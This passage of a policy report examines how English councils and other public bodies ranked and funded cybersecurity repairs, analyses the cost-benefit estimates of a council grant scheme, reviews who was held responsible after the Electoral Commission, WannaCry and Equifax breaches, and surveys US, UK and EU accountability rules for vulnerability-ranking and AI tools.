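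The framework now also affects which councils get money. In January 2026 the ministry launched CAF Support, a £6 million fund to help 52 councils that had completed the assessment carry out the priority actions in their improvement plans. The average is no more than about £115,000 per council. The weakest councils may be the least able to complete the assessment, and without it they cannot get this help. The ministry has tried to reduce this problem by offering more than 200 councils £15,000 each for preparatory work, such as identifying critical systems.

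### What an 83% reduction in risk means

The evaluators had progress reports from all 192 councils in Cyber Support and interviewed 26 of them. They had no comparable group of councils without grants. MHCLG's *Local Digital programme evaluation* (2026), the summary published on 22 June, says that this and a general lack of earlier data ruled out a statistical estimate of the wider programme's effect. Instead, the evaluators relied largely on the interviews to judge how many of the repairs the councils would have made without the grants.

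Their main measure was a points system. Each unfinished repair scored ten points if high-risk, five if medium-risk and one if low-risk, and a finished repair scored zero. The total across all councils fell by 83% between March 2021 and January 2025.

| Area of repair | Points in March 2021 | Reduction by January 2025 | Share of known ransomware defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 12,732 | 82% | 1% |
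| Control of user accounts and access (Active Directory) | 8,004 | 87% | 31% |
| Logging and monitoring | 5,886 | 71% | 9% |
| Operating systems | 4,257 | 88% | 4% |
| Active Cyber Defence, mostly free NCSC tools | 2,506 | 82% | not given |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | 2,494 | 90% | 4% |
| Annual IT health checks | 1,939 | 86% | 5% |
| Total | 37,818 | 83% | 53% |

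The ministry's 2025 announcement called this "an 83% reduction in initial risk". The figure means that councils reported finishing repairs worth 83% of the points in their plans, not that they were 83% less likely to suffer an attack. A new weakness that appeared in 2023 would not have raised the total.

The last column comes from a separate exercise in which the evaluators compared the plans with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The plans covered about half of the known defences against ransomware. Backups had a third of the points but provided only 1% of the defences, because they help a council recover from an attack and do little to stop one. Backups may be what a council needs most after an attack, but a programme that ranked repairs by how many attack methods they block would have put them last.

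### Annualised loss expectancy

To compare the repairs with their cost, the evaluators needed to express their benefits in pounds. They used annualised loss expectancy (ALE), which is expected loss measured per year. If a given kind of event happens $f$ times a year on average and costs $L$ each time, then

$$\text{ALE}=f\times L .$$

Suppose a council has a 4% chance each year of an attack that would cost £2.5 million, as Copeland's did. The 4% is invented. The council's annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is £100,000. A repair that cuts the chance to 1% lowers the ALE to £25,000, so it is worth £75,000 a year.

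The council will lose nothing from this kind of attack in most years and £2.5 million in a bad one, so it will never lose £100,000 in a single year. ALE is also the same for a £100,000 loss every year and a £10 million loss once a century, though a small council could absorb the first and might not be able to pay for the second.

EPSS is a worldwide forecast, so it cannot supply $f$. The evaluators built their own model and developed its estimates of attack frequency with the Government Actuary's Department. They took the range of possible costs from two past ransomware attacks on councils. They used each council's completed repairs to estimate how far its ALE had fallen, and credited Cyber Support with part of the reduction. The share was 95% for backups, operating systems and logging, 80% for account controls, multi-factor authentication and the NCSC's tools, and only 5% for health checks,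 which councils needed anyway to meet the rules for connecting to a government network.

### How reliable is the estimate of £2.20 per pound?

By the model's estimate, Cyber Support reduces councils' expected losses by £11.5 million a year. That would be £115 million over ten years from 2025, but the evaluators reduced it to £63.8 million by applying the Treasury's standard discount of 3.5% a year and a further 11% factor, based on rising cyber insurance prices, to allow for new threats reducing the benefits. The scheme cost £28.9 million after adjusting for inflation, including consultants and officials, so the benefit was about £2.20 for every pound spent.

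The evaluators gave no range around this figure. Because the model multiplies frequency by loss, an error in either changes the result by the same proportion. If the frequency were half the estimate, the benefit would be about £1.10 per pound. If the loss per attack were also half the estimate, the benefit would fall to 55p, and the scheme would have cost more than it saved.

As a rough check, saving £11.5 million a year would mean preventing four or five attacks as costly as Copeland's, or a single very expensive one. The minister Jim McMahon said in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the ministry had helped councils respond to two ransomware incidents in the previous 12 months. There might have been more incidents without the repairs, but it is hard to estimate a frequency from so few. He also said that the ministry had not historically collected data on what ransomware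 costs councils. The model therefore relied on a very small sample of two attacks, and the evaluators had to assume that future attacks would resemble past ones.

The estimate is too low in some respects because the model leaves out losses avoided before 2025 and harms that are hard to price, such as the exposure of confidential records and the disruption of services, which residents are most likely to notice. The model also leaves out what councils spent of their own money on finishing the plans, because nobody could say how much it was, and this pushes the estimate up.

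At £11.5 million a year, the benefits also have to last about two and a half years to cover the cost, even without discounting. Several councils worried that they could not afford to renew the licences they had bought with a one-off grant. If protection generally lapsed after two years, the scheme would lose money.

The evaluators were more confident in this result than in those for the ministry's other digital schemes, because they had detailed data on each council's repairs. The data are good evidence that councils did the repairs, but give little indication of how many attacks the repairs will prevent. The scheme was plausibly worth its cost, but the figure of £2.20 is much less certain than it looks.

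### Spending £100,000

Suppose a council has £100,000 to spend and three possible repairs. The figures are invented.

| Repair | Cost | Reduction in ALE | Reduction per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90,000 | £120,000 | £1.33 |
| B | £50,000 | £80,000 | £1.60 |
| C | £50,000 | £70,000 | £1.40 |

If the council ranks repairs by the size of the reduction, it buys A, saves £120,000 a year and has £10,000 left, which is not enough for B or C. If it ranks them by the reduction per pound, it buys B and C and saves £150,000 a year. A list that shows how much risk each repair removes but not its cost would therefore lead the council to the worse choice.

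The better choice depends heavily on the estimates. Suppose B prevents an attack that would cost £400,000 and happens once every five years, which gives the £80,000 in the table. If the attack happens only once every ten years, B saves £40,000 a year. B and C together then save £110,000, and A becomes the better purchase. The two options are equal if the attack happens once every eight years. Few councils have enough evidence to tell whether an attack is likely every five years or every ten.

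After this change, ranking by reduction per pound no longer works either. C still ranks first, at £1.40, so the council would buy C, be unable to afford A, and spend the rest on B. To find the best answer, it has to compare combinations of repairs that fit the budget. Software can do this easily for three repairs and reasonably well for hundreds, but someone still has to supply the costs and frequencies.

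The savings may also overlap. If B is a better backup system and C is a second proof of identity at login, both reduce the loss from the same ransomware attack, so the council cannot add £80,000 and £70,000 to get the total saving. With the original figures, A would be the better purchase if the overlap were more than £30,000.

### Money follows what people and tools can assess

A ranking can distort spending even if every score in it is right, because some problems never get a score. The best evidence comes from central government, where the GovAssure scheme uses the CAF to check departments' systems. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined the scheme in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). In GovAssure's first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems they considered critical. Independent reviewers then checked 58 of these and found significant gaps,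 including in how departments track their equipment, watch for attacks and plan their response.

Departments also had at least 228 legacy systems, which the Cabinet Office left out of GovAssure because many of the recommended protections cannot be applied to them. Departments themselves rated 63 of these systems as red, meaning that serious problems were both likely and damaging. But the ratings were not detailed, and the government did not know how vulnerable the systems were to attack. It could therefore make detailed improvement plans for the systems in GovAssure, but some of its most dangerous systems had no comparable assessment.

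In March 2024, departments lacked fully funded repair plans for 120 of the 228 old systems. This fits the argument that money goes to what people can measure, but does not prove it. The auditors mainly blamed financial pressure, and old systems are expensive to replace whether or not anybody has assessed them. GovAssure also relies on people rather than scanners, though Britain's central scanning service has a similar gap because it checks only machines that face the internet.

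Scanners also do not detect staff behaviour. Cyber Support's treatment plans left out training, although phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, is the most common type of incident. Some councils departed from the official list by spending part of their grants on training, and the evaluators' criticism of that list suggests that they were right.

### Bodies repair what somebody counts

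Annual IT health checks had the fewest risk points of the seven areas, and MHCLG's evaluation describes them as a low-risk area. Yet by December 2023 their risk points had fallen by 82%, the largest reduction of any area. The evaluation attributes this to the network rules that require the checks.

The points for testing whether councils could restore their files from backups fell by 82%, but interviews suggested that many councils had tested only once, when they installed the new system. One test was enough to complete the action in the plan, so a council could have a perfect score for testing and still discover during an attack that its backups no longer worked.

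Despite these problems, councils had removed 81% of the high-risk points by December 2023, compared with 66% of the medium-risk and 58% of the low-risk points. The plans evidently steered most of the effort towards the repairs that people had rated most urgent.

The lists in these cases were mostly the work of people. An automated list would probably create the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one, because software can recalculate a council's score every day and show it to managers. A team that wants to raise its score within days will choose repairs it can finish in that time.

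### Quick patches and long replacements

Ranking by short-term benefit also favours patches over replacements. Suppose protecting an old system costs £10,000 a year and prevents £20,000 of expected losses a year. Replacing it would cost £100,000 once and prevent £40,000 a year for ten years. In the first year, the temporary protection prevents £2 of losses per pound spent and the replacement prevents 40p. Over ten years, both cost £100,000, but the replacement prevents £400,000 of losses and the temporary protection prevents £200,000. The replacement would never come first in a list re-sorted every month by immediate benefit.

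The evidence from councils is consistent with this but has other explanations. In Cyber Support, the points for patching operating systems fell by 91%, but old systems remained a problem because councils depended on them and often had no suitable replacement. A security officer at one council said a database still ran on Windows 2003 because the department that used it "just refused to let it go". The council eventually switched it off. The delay happened because people defended a system they needed, not because of a ranking.

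Cyber Support also helped councils make large purchases they had put off. Much of the money went on replacing or moving backup systems, which the evaluators thought most councils would not have done without help. A separate fund for replacements can keep them from competing with patches for money every month.

### Suppliers that rank the problems they can solve

A company that sells both a scanner and a product for fixing certain weaknesses has a reason to rank those weaknesses highly. Even an honest company's scanner may detect those weaknesses best and miss others, because its engineers know most about the problems they work on. The evaluation of Cyber Support does not test this argument about incentives.

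It does show that suppliers influence which repairs councils make. Logging and monitoring, which help staff notice an attack in progress, had the smallest reduction in points. Councils wanted a service to monitor their systems at night and at weekends, but felt that suppliers were steering them towards contracts covering all their monitoring. One council took two years to find four companies willing to provide only the out-of-hours service. By contrast, councils made good progress on multi-factor authentication and account controls, partly because upgraded Microsoft licences included tools for both. A council might reasonably choose repairs that its existing supplier makes easy, but how easily it can buy a repair does not show how serious the risk is.

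A council can check for this bias by asking a supplier which of its ten highest-ranked problems it does not sell a solution for. The council could also compare the supplier's list with one from a source that sells nothing, such as the NCSC.

### Budgeting without a ranking

These faults matter more because the evidence suggests that councils and departments often do not spend money well without rankings. The National Audit Office found that some departments had significantly reduced their security programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities. Departments' leaders had not always recognised how cyber risk affected their goals, and their most senior boards often had no member with expertise in digital technology or security.

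Councils had similar difficulties. Their leaders tended to pay attention to security after hearing about an attack on another council, and often knew little about other kinds of risk. The head of security at a London borough told the evaluators that every manager considered their own system a top priority, so there were "loads of arguments" about which to restore first after an attack. If a budget depends on such arguments, the money may go to the most persuasive manager or to whichever risk was most recently in the news.

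An outside treatment plan helped some IT managers win these arguments. One said that senior managers were more open to improvements because the plan came from an independent third party. Another got a separate security budget for the first time. In both cases, the ranking only had to be better than what the council would have done without it.

The fair test of an automated ranking is therefore to compare how the same council would spend the same money with and without one. Nobody has run that test on English councils. The evaluators judged that most of the repairs would not otherwise have happened, which is some evidence for a central list with money attached, though the money may have mattered more than the list. A written ranking also has one practical advantage over an unrecorded discussion. Outsiders could criticise the survey's weights because officials had put numbers on them.

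## Who was held responsible when repairs were missed: the Electoral Commission, the NHS and Equifax

Even with money and a good ranking of what to fix first, somebody still has to install the patch. Official investigators later examined three breaches in which nobody had done so in time. Attackers entered the UK Electoral Commission's email server in 2021. Ransomware spread through the NHS in England in May 2017, and around the same time attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company.

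In all three cases, someone had already warned that the flaw was urgent, and none of the cases depended on an AI ranking. Microsoft had identified the flaw behind the Electoral Commission breach as critical, according to Computer Weekly. The NHS's technology agency had sent hospitals critical alerts, and Equifax's security team had told colleagues to patch within 48 hours. The cases are therefore better evidence of who gets blamed when a known flaw stays open than of how well tools rank flaws.

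### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents and their press coverage. She argues that people may wrongly assign responsibility to somebody who had little control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by intention.

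One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had helped create the situation they faced.

The idea fits a missed repair only if a particular person takes the blame, that person had little control, and an automated system contributed to the failure. If the person could easily have prevented the harm, blaming them may be correct.

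### The Electoral Commission

The Electoral Commission oversees elections in the UK. Its servers held the names and home addresses of about 40 million people on the electoral register. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, investigated the breach, and most of the dates below come from its *Reprimand*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Microsoft releases patches for ProxyShell, a set of three flaws in its Exchange email software |
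| 24 August 2021 | An attacker uses the flaws to enter the Commission's server and leaves behind web shells, small programs that accept commands over the internet |
| 3 October 2021 | A second attacker gets in the same way |
| 28 October 2021 | An employee reports that the server is sending spam, and a scan finds malware |
| 14 March 2022 | Attackers start to install more hidden ways in |
| 13 June and 2 August 2022 | Somebody uses one of the web shells from August 2021 |
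| 27 October 2022 | The attackers' access ends |
| 9 May 2024 | ICO issues its reprimand |

The Commission had about three months to install the patches before the first attack. The attackers had access for 429 days, including 364 after the employee reported spam. Installing the patches promptly would have closed this route. Even without them, a proper investigation in October 2021 might have prevented most of the exposure.

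Staff shut down and cleaned the server, and a second scan showed that the virus had gone, but at least one web shell was still there. The Commission also told the NCSC, which strongly recommended that an accredited company investigate the Commission's systems more widely. But the Commission thought the incident was isolated. It was also getting closer to moving its systems to the cloud, so it did only limited work on the old servers, although it knew they were out of date.

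This was a decision to wait for the next upgrade. Under CISA's 2026 table, a US agency could not have waited. It would have had three days to patch an exposed server with flaws like these, and would also have had to check for intruders.

The ICO found that the Commission had broken two security requirements of data-protection law. The Commission had no appropriate patching regime, and a report written during the incident listed eight further vulnerabilities on its servers. Its password controls were also poor. Auditors quickly cracked the passwords of 178 active accounts because those passwords were identical or similar to ones the service desk had issued. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, told the press it was "highly likely" that the breach would not have happened if the Commission had taken basic steps such as patching.

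A reprimand is a formal criticism. The ICO did not fine the Commission, order it to do anything further or name any individual. It took into account that the Commission had since brought in a contractor to support its systems, monitored its servers and required a second proof of identity at login. There is a reasonable case for this leniency, since a fine would have taken public money from a body already spending it on repairs. But voters could not choose a different commission to hold their details, and they first heard of the breach two years after it began, according to UKAuthority's *ICO reprimands Electoral Commission for cyber security shortcomings*.

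The ICO attributes every decision to the Electoral Commission, and the published reprimand omits the contractors' names. A voter can learn why the Commission rejected the NCSC's advice, but not who rejected it or whether that person had the authority to accept the risk on behalf of 40 million people. This problem is almost the opposite of a moral crumple zone. No operator took the blame for a machine's behaviour, and the Commission ran the server and could have patched it.

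### WannaCry and the NHS

WannaCry, ransomware that spread automatically between Windows computers, struck on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of these trusts and locked staff out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but were still disrupted, for example because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices. Five trusts diverted emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

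Microsoft had released a patch in March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts asking trusts to install it on 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, and again on 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Government departments had told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, but about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran it, and Microsoft no longer routinely patched it.

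NHS Digital could see the danger but could not make anyone act on it:

| Body | Power over a trust that had not patched |
|---|---|
| NHS Digital | Could send alerts and inspect trusts that agreed, but could not order repairs |
| NHS Improvement and the Care Quality Commission | Could order a trust to improve, but neither was mainly concerned with IT |
| Department of Health | Had overall national responsibility, but devolved the management of cybersecurity to local organisations |
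| The trust itself | Was responsible for its own security and could patch or isolate its machines |

No national body knew which trusts had followed the alerts, because there was no formal way of checking. NHS Digital and NHS England created one on the day of the attack, when they asked every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with an infection. Before then, the best evidence came from NHS Digital's voluntary inspections of 88 trusts, none of which had passed. NHS Digital's later review concluded that trusts with fairly mature security mostly followed its advice, while vulnerable ones did not act. If trusts with better security were also more likely to volunteer for inspection, the 148 uninspected trusts may have been in an even worse state.

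The list of infected trusts is also a poor guide to which trusts had been negligent. That evening a security researcher triggered a "kill-switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that the attack had reached earlier in the day, and NHS England thought the timing explained this better than any difference in security. A trust with the same unpatched computers could have escaped because the attack reached it later. The eight-week delay was not unusual either. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix known exploited flaws in 2025.

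The auditors also compared infections with inspectors' ratings of how well each trust was led, and found no clear relationship. Four of the infected trusts, or 12%, had the worst rating, compared with 7% of organisations that were not infected. That difference amounts to about two trusts. The inspectors had also not been looking closely at cybersecurity.

NHS England blamed the WannaCry infections mainly on local organisations that had not maintained good security. This was partly true, since every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems and could have protected itself, even without the patch, by managing its firewalls properly. But the auditors also criticised the Department of Health. Two reviews had warned it about cyberattacks in July 2016, and it did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes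 Amyas Morse, the head of the audit office, as saying that both the Department and the NHS needed to "get their act together". The investigation named no individual as responsible.

The closest example of a crumple zone here is trusts with medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that had Windows XP built in. Suppliers generally managed this equipment, the trusts could not update it themselves, and national bodies said that the suppliers' support was often poor. A trust blamed for an infected scanner would have been held responsible for a machine it only partly controlled. It could still have isolated the scanner from the rest of its network, though staff might then have had to move the images by hand. The comparison is also loose because Elish's idea concerns individuals, and the blame here fell on organisations.

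Afterwards, national bodies wrote to every trust's board asking it to ensure that staff had acted on all 39 alerts issued between March and May. NHS Digital also built a website, CareCERT Collect, where trusts report whether they have acted on each alert. These changes gave national bodies a record of compliance and raised the matter with people who had authority over a trust's budget. They did not by themselves give NHS Digital the power to order a repair. Today's central scanning service also lacks that power.

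### Equifax

Equifax is a private company that collects information about people's borrowing and sells it to lenders. Like voters and patients, most of the people whose data it lost had never chosen to deal with it. In 2017 attackers stole the data of more than 140 million Americans through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building websites.

On 8 March the US government's computer emergency team warned companies about the flaw, for which a patch was already available. The next day Equifax's security team emailed staff to tell them to install the patch within 48 hours, according to International Business Times UK. Some days later the team scanned for machines that still had the flaw, but the scan missed the vulnerable system, a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit records. The attackers began taking data in May, and staff did not notice them until the end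 of July.

Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as Equifax's chief executive, told Congress on 3 October that "the human error" was that the individual responsible for communicating the need to patch had not done so. He did not name the person. He also acknowledged that the scan had failed, but insisted that "the protocol was followed", as International Business Times reported.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If one person failed to pass on an instruction, staff did not follow the protocol, and if they did follow it, the protocol was inadequate because it let a critical flaw stay open for months. Either way, the company had arranged its defences so that one missed message and one faulty scan were enough to expose the data it held.

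A scan reliably catches what staff miss only if the two fail for different reasons. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 vulnerable machines, staff patch 95% of them, and a scan detects 90% of the remaining 50, so five stay vulnerable without anyone knowing. But if staff missed the 50 because they were not in the company's records, the scanner may not have been set to check them either, and all 50 could stay vulnerable. Equifax later told federal auditors that its mailing list had been out of date, so the email never reached the people who would have installed the patch. Someone forwarding the email might have solved the problem, but an accurate list would have solved it without relying on anyone to remember.

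The House of Representatives' oversight committee investigated for 14 months. Its Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and formally interviewed three former Equifax employees who had worked directly on IT. In their report, announced in the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), they called the breach "entirely preventable" and criticised the company for failing to appreciate and reduce its security risks. This criticism of the company's management is much broader than Smith's account of one person's mistake. Democratic staff published their own report the same day, *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018). They agreed that the investigation confirmed what was already known about the breach, but objected that the Republicans had ignored their proposals for reform.

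Of the three cases, Equifax comes closest to a moral crumple zone. Its chief executive, Smith, told Congress that one employee's error was a cause of the breach, but that employee had no control over the scanner that was supposed to catch such errors. The day before the hearing, Equifax had dismissed a senior vice-president, presumably the employee Smith meant, for not forwarding the email.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone still fits this case only partly. The employee was a senior vice-president rather than a junior operator watching a machine, and he could have forwarded the email. Smith also did not put all the blame on him. *Prepared Testimony of Richard F. Smith* (Smith, 2017) concedes that the company "did not live up to" its responsibility to protect the data. Smith told Congress that he took full responsibility, and he left without a bonus or severance pay. In Elish's account, blaming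 a person protects the technology, but Smith openly admitted that the scanner had failed. If blaming one employee protected anyone, it was the managers who had designed a process with so little margin for error.

Equifax also faced consequences that the Electoral Commission did not. According to GAO, the US tax authority ended one of its contracts with the company, and two federal regulators opened investigations.

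### Which records existed

To decide who was responsible, investigators needed to know who had received a warning, what they had done about it, which machines had the flaw, and who had decided to delay the repair.

| Question | Electoral Commission | NHS | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the warning or patch arrive? | Microsoft's release dates are public | NHS Digital had its alerts of 17 March and 28 April | The government notice and the internal email both survived |
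| Had staff installed the patch? | The Commission had no appropriate regime for patching | The centre had no record before 12 May | A scan had looked for the flaw and missed it |
| Which machines were at risk? | A report during the incident found eight more flaws on the servers | The centre held little information about trusts' equipment | The company's scan overlooked the machine that mattered |
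| Who decided to wait, and why? | ICO recorded the reason but named nobody | The centre did not know whether trusts had even listed the risk | Nobody is known to have decided to wait |

All three cases had good records of the warnings, because whoever sends a warning usually keeps a copy, but much worse records of what happened next. The National Crime Agency had to collect basic details, such as internet addresses and affected devices, from every NHS site because it could not get them centrally. At the Electoral Commission, investigators could not tell whether the second attacker had kept access after October 2021 or broken in again in March 2022.

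When the National Audit Office published its report, the NHS had also not calculated what WannaCry had cost it, and nobody had counted the cancelled GP appointments or the patients diverted from emergency departments. A trust calculating its expected loss from another such attack would then have had to guess what WannaCry had cost.

This imbalance in the records can distort blame. A dated email proves that somebody received a warning, but there is often no comparable proof that they lacked the staff, authority or information to act on it. An automated ranking could make the imbalance worse, because software can easily log each recommendation and who approved it. For example, an analyst with only 43 seconds for each finding might approve a list on which the model has wrongly marked a dangerous flaw as minor. After a breach, the log would show the analyst's approval, but unless somebody had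 also recorded the workload, it would not show that a proper check had been impossible. This case would meet all three conditions for a moral crumple zone, whereas none of the historical cases fully meets them.

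## Rules and procedures that keep a named official responsible

After the breaches at the Electoral Commission, the NHS and Equifax, investigators could usually establish who had received a warning, but rarely who had decided to delay a repair. American, British and European rules already make senior people answerable for security, but mostly for that of a whole organisation or system. A public body therefore needs its own procedure to make one of those people answerable for a particular unrepaired flaw.

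### Who answers in law

The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting its information in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. This duty covers systems that contractors run for the agency and includes obeying CISA's directives. The head must give the chief information officer, who appoints a security officer whose main job is information security, the authority to ensure compliance. The agency also needs a documented process for fixing deficiencies, and the head gets an annual report on its progress. Agencies may use automated tools to assess risk and must use them in testing, but the head remains responsible for the result.

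The same law requires an agency's annual report to Congress to summarise, for each major incident, the risk assessments the agency had made of the affected systems beforehand. An agency that had relied entirely on a supplier's ranking would have little to report.

The authorising official, who ranks below the agency head, decides whether a system may run. NIST defines this person as a senior federal official or executive with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of NIST's rule on these decisions, adds that the official must either oversee the system's budget or take responsibility for the work the system supports. A contractor or a program therefore cannot accept the risk on the agency's behalf. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the official decides after reading a package of documents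 that includes a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses and planned repairs.

This is close to what accountability for a missed repair requires, but the signature covers the whole system, and each agency chooses how often to renew it. If a tool re-sorts the system's findings every day, most decisions to wait will be made between signatures. Many people also share the work. The index of NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) has 19 entries, from the head of the agency to ordinary users, and the security officer may stand in for the authorising official. Each role is sensible, but after a breach each person can blame another. Directive 26-04 may help. Inside Privacy reports that it requires agencies' policies to set out clear roles and procedures for tracking repairs and enforcing the rules.

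In Britain, a department's accounting officer answers to Parliament for its spending. If a minister insists on spending that the officer considers improper or poor value, the officer can ask for the instruction in writing, and the minister then answers for it. A similar written instruction would be useful when a manager overrules a security team that wants to take a system offline.

The targets in the Government Cyber Action Plan put pressure on a department as a whole, but a target for the share of flaws repaired would not identify who accepted the risk of leaving the rest unrepaired. English councils have no accounting officer of their own. A chief finance officer has legal duties over a council's money and councillors answer to voters, so each council has to decide who may accept a cyber risk.

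Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an organisation's management body, such as its board, to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, which include handling vulnerabilities. The management body must also oversee those measures and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold it liable if the organisation breaks the rules on them. A board therefore can't treat the choice of a tool that ranks vulnerabilities as a purely technical matter.

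NIS2 covers central government and some regional bodies, but each country decides whether to include local councils. Article 20 also leaves in place national rules on the liability of public institutions, officials and elected politicians. Depending on the country, a mayor may therefore have a weaker personal duty than the director of a private water company.

### Do the rules on AI cover a tool that only ranks flaws?

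The main US rules on agencies' own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's list of memos showed no replacement in July 2026. The memo does not count a system as AI if people wrote all the rules that define its behaviour. It therefore covers EPSS and language models, which learn from data, but not CISA's decision table, even if the table postpones many repairs.

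Many products combine the two, and the memo applies only to the parts that use or rely on AI. In Arifin and colleagues' system, the memo would cover the language model's repair advice. The system also used a fixed cutoff, a CVSS score of 7, to determine which findings nobody would look at, but the memo would cover that cutoff only where a model had predicted the score.

The memo's strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, public safety, critical infrastructure or people's access to essential government services. If a team works through only the top 300 rows of a 40,000-row list, the ranking seems to be a principal basis for leaving the other 39,700. Having a person approve the list does not by itself change this, because under OMB's definition AI can be high-impact with or without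 human oversight. The memo also says that AI can cause harm when it "silently declines to take an action". This fairly describes ranking a dangerous flaw 9,000th, where the team would not reach it.

But an agency could reasonably reply that its analysts treat the ranking as one input among several, or that a single repair affects the public only indirectly. Ranking software flaws is not on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. For a use on that list, an official who thinks the presumption is wrong must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency that leaves its ranking tool out of the high-impact category has to do neither. Two agencies with the same product could easily reach opposite conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns of this kind of fragmentation across the federal government.

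If an agency classifies the tool as high-impact, it must test the tool before use, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. It must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. This signature is separate from the authorising official's, so an agency could have one signature for the tool and another for the server, but none for the decision to leave a particular flaw on that server.

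OMB's later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to language models whatever their use. It gave agencies until March 2026 to write its principles into their purchasing rules and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. Suppliers must also provide documents on how they trained the model, how they reduce its risks and how it scored in tests, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These documents would help a buyer of a triage tool, but the memo is mainly meant to keep bias out of the models, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

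Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments and their arm's length bodies to publish a description of certain tools. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that it covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". A tool that determines which weaknesses staff look at plausibly meets the first test. A department might object that these are internal technical decisions, and it would have a good reason not to publish the tool's cutoffs, but it could still publish the tool's purpose and the post responsible for it without helping an attacker. The government's AI Playbook also stresses human validation of high-risk decisions, according to a 2025 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), but this would apply only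 if someone had first classed leaving a flaw open as a high-risk decision.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that only ranks a water company's software flaws is therefore not high-risk on this ground. A product that could also shut down a pump to prevent physical damage would probably not qualify for the exclusion, because cybersecurity would not be its sole purpose.

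There is a case for the exclusion, since a slow approval process could keep useful tools from defenders. But the exclusion also removes duties that would have helped here, such as keeping logs and assigning oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Where NIS2 applies, the board is still accountable for how the organisation handles vulnerabilities, whether it uses a language model, a spreadsheet or no tool. General security law is therefore a firmer basis for accountability than the AI rules, whose application depends on how a tool works or how its user classifies it.

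### Tools that nobody has registered

Officials also have to know that a tool exists before they can apply these rules to it. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (August 2026) covered ten agencies in New South Wales, Australia, that used AI most or had the most to gain from it. All ten kept a register of AI, but four registered only the uses they had put through the state's formal assessment. If a team at one of those four skipped the assessment, its tool would not be in the register, so officials could not find the omission by checking the register.

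The auditors also selected 15 AI projects. Four had no cyber risk assessment, and two had no AI assessment because they began before the state introduced such assessments. An earlier audit found 357 AI tools, some of them for cybersecurity, in 21 of the state's 26 largest agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*.

Assigning an owner turned out to be the easy part. The auditors checked whether the ten agencies had considered AI in several areas of their management:

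| Area | Agencies that had considered AI |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable | 10 |
| Staff training | 8 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| IT policies, including testing | 4 |
| Purchasing and contracts | 1 |

If an agency has not changed its testing or its contracts, the owner may be unable to find out why a supplier's tool ranked a flaw low. The state does not require agencies to consider AI in purchasing, which partly explains the last row.

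The auditors' findings on ordinary security are just as relevant, because a ranking tool depends on the same records. Patching was among the requirements agencies met least often. Three of the ten agencies examined had not formally assessed the risk from each of their old systems, and two lacked substitute protections for systems that no longer get patches. Four agencies could not fully support their own compliance ratings with evidence. Agencies also did not have to report on requirements a contractor handled for them, although they remained accountable for the risk. In July 2026 the state tightened its policy with more detailed rules on how agency heads attest that they have approved non-compliance, a step towards having a named person sign for the requirements an agency does not meet.

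Britain has a similar gap because the government does not track AI models centrally. If researchers found that a particular model underrated flaws in medical devices, officials would have to ask each department whether it used that model. When Murray was asked whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government, he pointed to the published transparency records. In another answer that month, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he said departments were using a growing number of AI tools.

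### A procedure that a public body could adopt

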